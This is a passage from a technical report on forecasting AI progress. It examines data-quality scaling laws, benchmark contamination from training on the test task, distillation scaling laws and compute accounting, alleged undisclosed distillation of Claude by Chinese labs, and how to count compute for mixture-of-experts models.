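Ardalani and colleagues also projected their fits to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they treat as today's scale. At that scale, the best number of parameters differs between datasets by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182. The last figure is the product of the other two because, with compute fixed, a smaller model trains on proportionally more tokens.

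The largest runs on filtered data used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so these figures extrapolate by a factor of nearly 20,000. Some of the optima are also impossible to reach. For the set that passed the offensive-content and junk filters, the printed fit parameters imply training a model of about 5 billion parameters on more than 10^15 tokens, almost 400 times as much text as the team had before any filtering. The useful result for forecasters is that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is not a constant.

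The projected saving from deduplication needs even more caution. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text, and the team estimated that this made training 100 times more compute-efficient. They estimated that the loosest threshold, 0.7, needs 10 times less compute than exact deduplication and 300 times less than no deduplication. The first two figures together imply a 1,000-fold saving over no deduplication, rather than 300-fold, so these can only be rough readings of the projected curves.

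With the published parameters, exact deduplication reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 13 at 10^21 FLOP and 35 at the scale of Llama 3.1. The factor reaches 100 only near 10^27 FLOP. Most of this increase comes from the fitted loss floor, which is 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after it. At the scale of Llama 3.1, the difference in floors accounts for 0.45 of the total loss gap of about 0.58. However, the team's appendix classes any floor below 0.1 as a failed estimate, which would include the 0.05 floor used here.

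Even the 13-fold figure is doubtful. It relies on an optimum of about 770 billion tokens for the text with duplicates, although no run on filtered data went beyond 40 billion. It also relies on a predicted loss of 6.4, which is very high even for unfamiliar text. Deduplication clearly helped in these experiments, but a forecast should not count it as a hundredfold multiplier.

### How a better dataset becomes the worse one

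The fits for rewritten text are better behaved, and two of them illustrate how a ranking can reverse. Both datasets mix question-and-answer pairs with ordinary web text:

- Two thirds questions and answers: L = 14,201/N^0.48 + 4,194/D^0.337 + 1.53
- One third questions and answers: L = 5,445/N^0.41 + 4,791/D^0.341 + 1.41

The table gives the loss of each when N and D are split as well as possible under C = 6ND.

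| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, two thirds rewritten | Loss, one third rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 4.90 | 5.51 |
| 10^21 | 2.88 | 3.15 |
| 10^23 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 10^25 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| 10^27 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

At 10^21 FLOP, where the team had runs, a developer would need about 2.4 times as much compute to match the mixture with more rewritten text using the other mixture. The curves cross near 2 × 10^24 FLOP. By the scale of Llama 3.1, the mixture with more rewritten text needs several times more compute than the other, although it did better in every small comparison.

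This reversal happens only because the mixture with more rewritten text has a floor 0.12 higher. That mixture has the steeper compute curve, with an exponent of 0.198 against 0.186, and its reducible loss is lower at every scale in the table. A higher floor is plausible, since a model trained mostly on question-and-answer pairs sees less of the variety in ordinary prose. But the floor is the fitted number that small runs determine least reliably, and nobody has observed the crossing, which lies about 600 times beyond the largest run.

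The comparison also leaves out the compute spent on rewriting. At 10^21 FLOP, the better mixture uses about 110 billion tokens, of which Mistral 7B generated about 74 billion. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes about 10^21 FLOP, as much as the training run. If each developer had to do the rewriting, the 2.4-fold saving would shrink to about 1.5-fold. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, rewriting would add only a few per cent to the compute, and it would also add little per run if many runs shared the text.

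### Small runs often rank datasets correctly

Developers routinely choose their data by training small models on each candidate dataset, which relies on the rankings usually holding for larger models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared every pair of datasets by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The ranking at 150 million parameters picked the better dataset at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

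The team tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes, and none did better than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. Unlike a single-size ranking, a fitted curve can in principle predict that one dataset's trend will cross another's, but extrapolation adds its own errors. The team often saw trends cross, but repeated runs on one dataset could differ by a couple of percentage points, which made real crossings hard to tell from noise.

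These results are compatible with the projected reversals. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters at a fixed token ratio raises compute only about 44-fold, and all of DataDecide's runs used less than 10^21 FLOP. The two mixtures in the table keep the same ranking up to about 1,000 times that compute. Forecasters also can't infer from a correct ranking how large the gain will be.

Dataset rankings can also be wrong because of the training settings, regardless of scale. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version of it with stricter deduplication. DCLM gave the lower loss at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave the lower loss at a slightly higher rate. Researchers usually train on every candidate dataset with identical settings, which favours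 whichever dataset suits those settings, whereas a developer would tune the settings for the final run to the chosen data.

The explanation lies in how the loss changes over one training step. If the step is tiny, the change in test loss depends only on how closely the update follows the direction that would lower it. With a larger step, the curvature of the loss also matters, and its effect grows with the square of the learning rate and can outweigh the first. The team therefore proposed comparing datasets at a learning rate far too low for normal training. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between results from the small model and from individually tuned models of 1 billion parameters to above 0.95. The fix takes little compute, but it was not tested on target models larger than 1 billion parameters. It also gives another reason to doubt the exact exponents of Ardalani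 and colleagues, since one learning rate is unlikely to have suited all 23 of their datasets equally well.

### Scarce and repeated data

The comparisons so far assume a supply of fresh text, which strict filtering reduces. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute.

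Under the loss law, a fixed dataset size D leaves a penalty of B/D^β that a larger model can't remove. In practice, loss under the standard recipe eventually rose instead of levelling off. Repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes a model with 300 million parameters overfitted, and its loss on new text rose while its loss on the training text kept falling. Enlarging the model too far also led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team put the standard recipe's best loss at about 3.75.

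Much stronger weight decay stopped the overfitting. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily with model size, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent of 1.02 is about three times the corresponding exponent in the Chinchilla law. The team then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17.

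They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. That figure is for a limit nobody can reach, so the results for models they did train are a safer guide. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data, and a single one to using 2.09 times as much. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the advantage stays roughly constant as data grows, but frontier models train on thousands of times more text, so applying the result to them is a long extrapolation.

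Such a recipe lowers the minimum loss that a developer who has run out of new text can reach. The standard recipe could not reach a loss of 3.43 on those 200 million tokens with any amount of compute, so the compute multiplier there is infinite. A forecaster who assumed the standard recipe and a fixed stock of text, and concluded that progress would stall, would underestimate what developers can do with the same text. The new recipe uses far more compute per token, but compute is the resource that is growing.

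### What the loss leaves out

Average loss can hide changes that matter to particular users. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 85 models on each of three datasets, with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP per model, and tracked how the gaps between kinds of text changed with scale. On Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten web pages, the humanities questions in MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) went from 21% behind the science questions to 4% behind. On DCLM, the same gap narrowed only to 12%. Relative to American English, loss on Canadian English improved with scale, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind on all three datasets.

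A more serious problem for capability forecasts is that training data can resemble a benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". A developer can do it without using any actual test questions, for example by adding worked examples of question answering to the pretraining text or by choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

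Researchers took 56 base models (models without separate fine-tuning) and fitted accuracy to the logarithm of training compute, with an extra term for models trained after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on the maths test GSM8K, which looks like a large gain in training efficiency. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 200 million tokens of maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point, mainly because the older models improved so much.

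The practice material might have suited the older models better, so the team checked its fine-tuning settings for this. It also reproduced the original gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which gave them leads of 9 and 22 points over the rest, close to the leads of the newer models. These leads disappeared when the team fine-tuned both groups further.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by taking the answer text that the model gives the highest probability, and the newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the team listed the same answers as lettered options and had the models pick one, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points, respectively. Scoring MMLU by answer text also eliminated their lead on that benchmark. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions but apparently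 had no more knowledge. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the questions were the same in both formats. Because answer-text scoring directly uses the model's next-token probabilities, the result suggests that scores rose without a comparable improvement in what the loss measures.

The adjustment reduced the apparent progress in the best score available for a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its original size. Without practice, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until about 10^22 FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and a straight line against log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

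Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this to 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, giving 61 models the same fine-tuning for each one. The average agreement between benchmark rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Loss also predicted scores well again, and for base models even the loss before fine-tuning predicted the ranking afterwards. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The ECI's assumption of a single dimension evidently holds better for models given the same fine-tuning than for models as released.

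The same question arises for models trained to reason. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with published fine-tuned versions of it, whose reported scores averaged 27 points higher. They gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the test questions without answers, rewarding whichever answer the model produced most often. The lead almost vanished, although versions distilled from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Models did almost as well on a half of the test that the researchers had held back, so the result doesn't seem to depend on training on the test questions themselves.

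For any single model, practice can fairly be counted as a real improvement, because people use models as developers release them, and a model that handles a format well is more useful in that format. In a trend line, however, practice on a given kind of task can close the gap only once, so a forecaster who reads the jump after 2023 as a rate of progress will project it repeatedly. Direct scores also understated what the older models could do, since anyone with their weights could have gained most of the missing points by fine-tuning on a few hundred million tokens, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training them.

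## Distillation from stronger models

A model that trains on web pages rewritten by another model picks up some of what that model has learned. Distillation deliberately transfers knowledge from a stronger model, the teacher, to a new one, the student. The student is then more capable than would be expected from its own training compute.

### Forms of distillation

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the single token that came next in the text. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every token in the vocabulary. After "the capital of Australia is", the text supplies only "Canberra", while a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are more plausible. The student's loss at each position is −Σ p(a) log q(a), summed over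 all tokens a, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. This method, called probability matching, requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and in its simplest form both models must divide text into the same tokens.

Training on text the teacher wrote requires much less access. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss. Anyone who can query a model can do this, even if its developer keeps the weights secret. One weakness is that the student trains only on the teacher's own reasoning, so it has no examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher would not have made.

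On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student generate its own attempt, then scoring each token by the probability the teacher assigns to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this can be much more efficient than reinforcement learning (RL). An RL reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The teacher scores every token, so the information it provides grows with the length of the attempt.

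### A scaling law for students

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied probability matching with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 512 billion tokens from C4, a collection of English web text, and gave the students no target except the teacher's probabilities. They described the student's loss on real text as

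L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · [A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β]^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants, separate from those in the Chinchilla law. The last bracket describes how much the student's limited size and data raise its loss. The factors before it describe how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate.

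The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are the same. The scaling law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

The teacher's loss, L_T, replaces the floor E in the ordinary loss law because a student with unlimited parameters and data would end up copying its teacher exactly. The choice of teacher therefore sets the floor for the student's loss. In the experiments, though, some students larger than their teachers reached a lower loss than the teacher, then lost this advantage when they trained on many more tokens. The formula can't predict a loss below L_T because it adds only positive terms to L_T.

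One of the fitted law's two conditions for distillation to be more efficient than ordinary training is that the student's training budget is modest for its size. With enough tokens, ordinary training catches up with distillation and then overtakes it, unless the teacher is ideal for that student. This happens because a student's size limits what it can represent however it is trained, so a teacher can only help it approach that limit faster. Larger students need a larger training budget before ordinary training catches up. For a student of fixed size, the compute multiplier from distillation therefore shrinks as training continues, and it falls below 1 close to the lowest loss that size can reach.

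The other condition is that the teacher already exists or has further uses. When the team counted the compute used to train the teacher toward a single student, ordinary training did better at every compute budget except very large ones, where the two methods tied. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher is therefore generally better off training the small model for longer.

Larger students also need better teachers. Every distilled student with 198 million parameters beat its counterpart trained without distillation, but among students with 1.82 billion parameters, only those whose teachers were trained with 10^21 FLOP did. Training a student of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the teachers with the next most compute had used 3 × 10^20. In these experiments, the larger students benefited only when the teacher was trained with more compute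 than the student.

These results help explain why earlier reports conflicted. Distillation in pretraining had improved Google's Gemma models and Apple's models, but another group had found that it made models worse. Both findings can be correct if the budgets and teachers differed.

The law is less informative about the distilled models that have attracted the most attention since 2025, which learned to reason by training on text a teacher model wrote. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to apply to this method but did not test it. Most of their models scored close to chance on GSM8K and MMLU, so the experiments show little about how distillation affects reasoning.

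### Why a stronger teacher can yield a worse student

As a teacher improves, its loss L_T falls, which lowers the student's loss. But the factor multiplying the term for the student's own limitations also rises, which increases the student's loss. Beyond some point the second effect is larger and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In this setting, teacher and student approximate a target by adding up simple components. Each model can use only a certain number of components, and the total size of its coefficients (the root of the sum of their squares) has a limit. Suppose the target has four components, each with a coefficient of 1, and the limit is 1 for both models. A teacher that can use only the first component sets its coefficient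 to 1 and has an error of 1.73. A teacher that can use all four sets each coefficient to 0.5 to stay within the limit, and its error is 1.0. A student that can use only the first component copies the teacher's coefficient for it, so the student's error is 1.73 with the weaker teacher and 1.80 with the stronger one.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. In the experiments, the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew steadily as teachers improved, which suggests that stronger teachers relied more on patterns their students could not reproduce. The team also trained very small networks on an artificial task that mixed easy and hard cases, and found that a teacher of fixed size eventually became worse for its student as the teacher trained on more data. The capacity gap therefore depends on how much the teacher has learned, and comparing parameter counts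 alone can miss it.

If a stronger teacher would produce a worse student, developers can use a weaker teacher or teach through a model of intermediate size. Because existing teachers remain available, a stronger frontier model never has to make students worse, though it may not improve the smallest ones.

### Three counts of one student's compute

Busbridge and colleagues split the compute behind a distilled model into three terms:

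C = 3F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·D_S + 3F(N_T)·D_T

F(N) is the compute a model with N parameters needs to process one token, N_T is the teacher's parameter count, and D_T is the number of tokens the teacher was trained on. The three terms are the compute for training the student, for running the teacher over the student's tokens to get the teacher's probabilities, and for training the teacher. With the usual approximation F(N) ≈ 2N, the first term becomes the standard 6ND.

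In a hypothetical example, a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 400 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The student scores as well as an ordinary model trained with 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Implied compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10^22 | about 9 |
| Also the teacher's outputs on the student's tokens | 8.5 × 10^23 | about 0.5 |
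| Also the teacher's own training | 3.7 × 10^25 | about 0.01 |

Producing the teacher's outputs alone takes nearly 17 times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher has 50 times as many parameters and running a model over a token takes a third of the compute of training on it.

On a plot of capability against compute, the student has the same capability in all three cases, but its compute varies by a factor of almost 770. With the smallest figure, it sits far above the curve for ordinary models and looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. Counting the teacher's outputs moves it somewhat below the curve. With the full count, it looks very inefficient, because an ordinary model would have needed only about 1/84 of the compute to reach the same capability.

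The smallest count is right for predicting what a developer can build with a teacher's saved outputs, and the middle one applies if the developer must run the teacher first. The full count is all the compute needed to produce this student, and it falls as more students share the teacher. If 100 students like this one split the teacher's training compute, each accounts for about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, most of it for the teacher's outputs. A forecaster mainly needs to use the same count for every model in the fit, which few public datasets allow.

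Training on teacher-written text changes the count much less, because there is so little text. Suppose the same 400-billion-parameter teacher writes 400,000 answers averaging 10,000 tokens each. Writing them takes about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training the student on them takes another 1.9 × 10^20. Together these add only 7% to the student's original 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so this kind of distillation moves a model almost straight up on the plot.

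### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The clearest way to measure what a teacher adds is to train one copy of a small model on the teacher's outputs and another with RL alone. DeepSeek trained its large model R1 mostly by RL, then used R1's reasoning to train other developers' smaller open models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that these distilled models surpassed the original instruction-tuned versions, but that comparison can't separate the teacher's contribution from the benefit of further training on reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports a more informative comparison, in which the distilled models also outperformed a small model that had received the same RL directly. The distilled versions of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

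Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) gives training compute as well as scores, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reproduces the figures. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, RL brought a model to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. The 1,800 GPU-hours presumably exclude the teacher's own training, so the reduction applies to developers who already have a suitable teacher.

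On-policy distillation saves compute over RL mainly because it needs fewer updates. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that a single update takes a similar amount of compute with either method. Both require two forward passes and one backward pass, and using a teacher slightly larger than the student adds only slightly to that. A hybrid of the two methods ran faster than RL after the initial stage of training, because the student learned its teacher's more concise reasoning and wrote shorter attempts.

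Models can also learn reasoning from teacher-written text, but they need a lot of it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters reached 60% on the same AIME after training on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. The experimenters estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

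*RLiD* (2026) reports the teacher's RL compute beside the student's, which is rare. The students played text-based games by picking actions from a menu. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a success rate of 80–86% after 11 to 14 GPU-hours of its own RL. After copying the decisions of a Qwen3.5 teacher, it succeeded in at least 99% of unseen games, and the RL that followed took 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours.

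Results on two puzzles show how much the compute comparison depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. On a version of Countdown, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, RL alone took the student to 57.9% in 2.7 GPU-hours. Distillation from a teacher followed by 2.6 GPU-hours of RL took it to 70.2%, but the teacher's own RL had taken 5.8 GPU-hours. The total of 8.4 GPU-hours is about three times the compute used by RL alone, though the score was also higher. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the scores were similar, at 77.2% for RL alone and 75.5% with a teacher. RL alone took 3.5 to 4 GPU-hours. After distillation, the student's RL took only 0.8 to 2.5, but adding the teacher's 2.9 brings the total to 3.7 to 5.4, which removes most or all of the saving.

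On Countdown, the student also beat its teacher after copying alone, scoring 69.3% to the teacher's 67.4%. The researchers had kept only the teacher's decisions from games it won, so the student learned from better play than the teacher's average. A teacher's score is therefore not a strict upper limit for students trained on selected examples.

Distillation does not always work better than RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RL improved Qwen2.5 base models more than distillation did at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The teacher, the training questions and the effort put into each method can evidently change which one does better. The tenfold saving for Qwen3 therefore shows how large the benefit of distillation can be under good conditions, but it is a poor estimate of the benefit in general.

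### Small models move with the frontier

A distilled model's capability depends on both its own training compute and the best teacher available at the time of training. A new frontier model therefore lets developers train better small models with the same compute and techniques. The curve for small models then rises because of compute used to train the teacher, which is plotted at the teacher's data point.

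The earlier example can be extended to estimate roughly how large this effect is. On a logarithmic scale, 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP is about a third of the way from the student's 4.8 × 10^22 to the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25. If distillation always closed a third of this gap, the multiplier, counting only the student's compute, would be the cube root of the ratio of the teacher's compute to the student's. The last column shows the result when a teacher with 4.5 times as much compute arrives a year later.

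| Student's compute (FLOP) | Multiplier with the first teacher | Multiplier with next year's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10^22 | 9.1 | 15 |
| 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Every student model becomes 65% more efficient in a year, although the only change in its training recipe is the teacher. A forecaster who tracked only small models would record this as algorithmic progress and might project it indefinitely. But if frontier training runs stopped growing, these gains would end once developers had learned what they could from the existing teachers.

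The multiplier also shrinks as the student's compute approaches the teacher's, so distilled students improve with their own compute only two thirds as steeply as ordinary models do. If a forecaster mixes distilled small models with undistilled large ones, the fitted slope will be too shallow. It would also be a mistake to apply a ninefold gain measured on small models to the next frontier model, which has no stronger model to learn from and so gains nothing from distillation.

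The one-third rule is only an illustration. The results of Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the true share depends on the student's size and training length, and that very small students may gain nothing from a better teacher. But the general pattern should hold wherever developers distil from frontier models. It helps explain why the compute needed to match an existing level of capability can fall so fast (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that it halves every two months) while the frontier advances more slowly.

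### Undisclosed teachers

Dropping distilled models from efficiency estimates, as Ho and colleagues did, works only if analysts know which models were distilled. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for RL, not only to generate text to copy.

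When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, a lab can start distilling from a stronger model about a day after its release.

Anthropic later reported much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and says the company used them to distil Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The teacher model's developer would find such a purchase hard to detect, because the buyer never has to query the model itself.

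US agencies and other American developers have made similar accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory that the National Security Agency published on 8 September. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Anthropic first accused it in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese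 firm lack substance*). The same article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back China's technology.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in concluding that their progress depends on American models. It is also one of the few parties able to see the traffic. Its figures are specific enough to be serious evidence of large-scale copying, but they count exchanges, and nobody has published how much capability the accused companies gained. EconoTimes makes the same point about distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Just Security goes further, arguing that China's apparent efficiency gains clearly did not come from engineering alone. That may well be true, but the share that came from teacher models can't be determined from the number of exchanges.

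The numbers of exchanges are large enough to matter. The Qwen3 base model reached 60% on the AIME with 400,000 answered prompts. Over 30 times as many exchanges are attributed to MiniMax and nearly 380 times as many to Alibaba, although the February total for DeepSeek is less than half of 400,000. Not every exchange became training text, since some of the companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean data or write software.

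The effects of undisclosed distillation can also pass from one model to the next. *RLiD* used a Qwen3.5 model as its teacher. If Anthropic is right about Qwen 3.5, the students in those experiments may have learned indirectly from Claude, and the 5.8 GPU-hours listed for the Countdown teacher leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train Claude. Academic researchers use Qwen models very widely, so an undisclosed teacher could affect many experiments without the researchers knowing.

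The possible error in a trend depends on how many models had hidden teachers and how much efficiency they gained from them. If 30% of the models in a 2026 dataset became nine times as efficient this way, and none of the 2024 models did, the geometric mean of efficiency in 2026 would appear 1.9 times too high. Over two years, that would make the annual rate of progress appear about 1.4 times too high, so a true rate of 3× a year would look like 4.2×.

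Estimates based on the least training compute used to reach each level of capability are even more vulnerable, because a single model with undisclosed distillation can set that minimum and add the full ninefold error to the trend. Distillation can also distort comparisons between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found up to a 61-fold difference in efficiency. Part of that difference could come from access to better teachers, but public data offer no reliable way to tell how much.

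## Mixture-of-experts models

The compute used to train a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is easy to overcount because each token passes through only a small part of the network. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding much compute per token, which changes the capability that a given amount of training compute produces.

### How routing works

A standard transformer is called a dense model in this context. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes every token with the same parameters. An MoE layer replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, an open model that DeepSeek (2024) describes in detail, has 256 experts in most layers, plus a shared expert that processes every token. An MoE layer receives each token as a vector and processes it in three steps.

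1. The router scores every expert. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned vector for that expert, and a sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
2. The layer picks the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do no computation for this token.
3. The eight experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score divided by the sum of the eight scores. It then adds the shared expert's output and the original vector.

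With only two chosen experts, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would give weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

An unregulated router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the rest undertrained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually counter this with a penalty in the training loss, but a large penalty harms the model. DeepSeek relies mainly on a correction that is added to each expert's routing score when the layer picks experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the correction falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

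### Total and active parameters

A model's total parameters are all the numbers it stores. Its active parameters are those it uses to process any one token, including the attention parameters, the shared expert and the chosen experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) explains the gap with a layer-by-layer parameter count. An MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 11.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its 257 experts. Each expert has about 44 million, so the nine that process a token have 396 million together. The model's first three layers are dense, and each one's feed-forward network has exactly the same number of parameters as those nine experts. An MoE layer therefore does about as much computation per token as a dense layer with a twentieth of its parameters.

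In the training compute formula C ≈ 6ND, N has to be the number of active parameters, because the factor of 6 counts operations per parameter per token, and a token uses only the experts it is routed to. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

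DeepSeek's hardware figures rule out the higher count. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The lower count implies about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is plausible. The higher count implies 6,200 trillion, roughly three times the chip's peak speed even in fast 8-bit arithmetic.

Overcounting compute 18-fold makes the predicted reducible loss 40% too low under the Chinchilla compute exponent of 0.178, so a very efficient model would appear to perform much worse than the curve predicts. The same mistake would also affect estimates for DeepSeek-R1, which was built on V3. It could also put a model on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold.

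The corrected formula still leaves out the part of attention that grows with context length. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a fuller count at a context length of 2,048 tokens and found that the two nearly agreed, with the gap shrinking as models grew. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the formula consistently underestimates compute at a context length of 8,192. Its small models used between 7 and 17 operations per active parameter instead of 6, although the best designs moved closer to 6 as compute increased.

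### Sparsity and granularity

Sparsity is the share of the model that a token does not use. Researchers measure it in different ways, which makes their fits hard to compare. DeepSeek-V3's sparsity is 96.9% when measured by routed experts but 94.5% when measured by all parameters, since the attention parameters are always active. The difference is larger for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one of eight MoE designs compared in *The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025). Each token uses one of its 128 experts and 4.3% of its parameters, so its sparsity is 99.2% by experts but 95.7% by parameters.

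Granularity describes how finely the feed-forward part of a model is divided into experts. A layer that uses 4 of 16 small experts has the same sparsity as one that uses 1 of 4 large experts, but a higher granularity. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet measure granularity by the number of experts active at once, while others compare the width of an expert with the width of the model or of a dense feed-forward network. DeepSeek-V3 has a granularity of 8, 7 or 9, depending on the definition.

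Finer experts help because they can combine in more ways. Suppose a model must answer questions on three topics in three languages. It needs nine experts if only one is active at a time, one for each pair, but six if two are active, three for the topics and three for the languages. A layer that activates eight of 256 experts can combine them in about 4 × 10^14 ways. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet proved that some functions computed by a fine-grained layer can't be closely approximated by a coarser layer with the same number of active parameters and far fewer combinations. The proof concerns what a layer can represent, and training may not find such solutions. Finer experts also make routing slower.

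### A loss law with sparsity in it

Abnar and colleagues trained MoE models with 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP each, at sparsities from 0 to 98% of experts. They extended the Chinchilla loss law to

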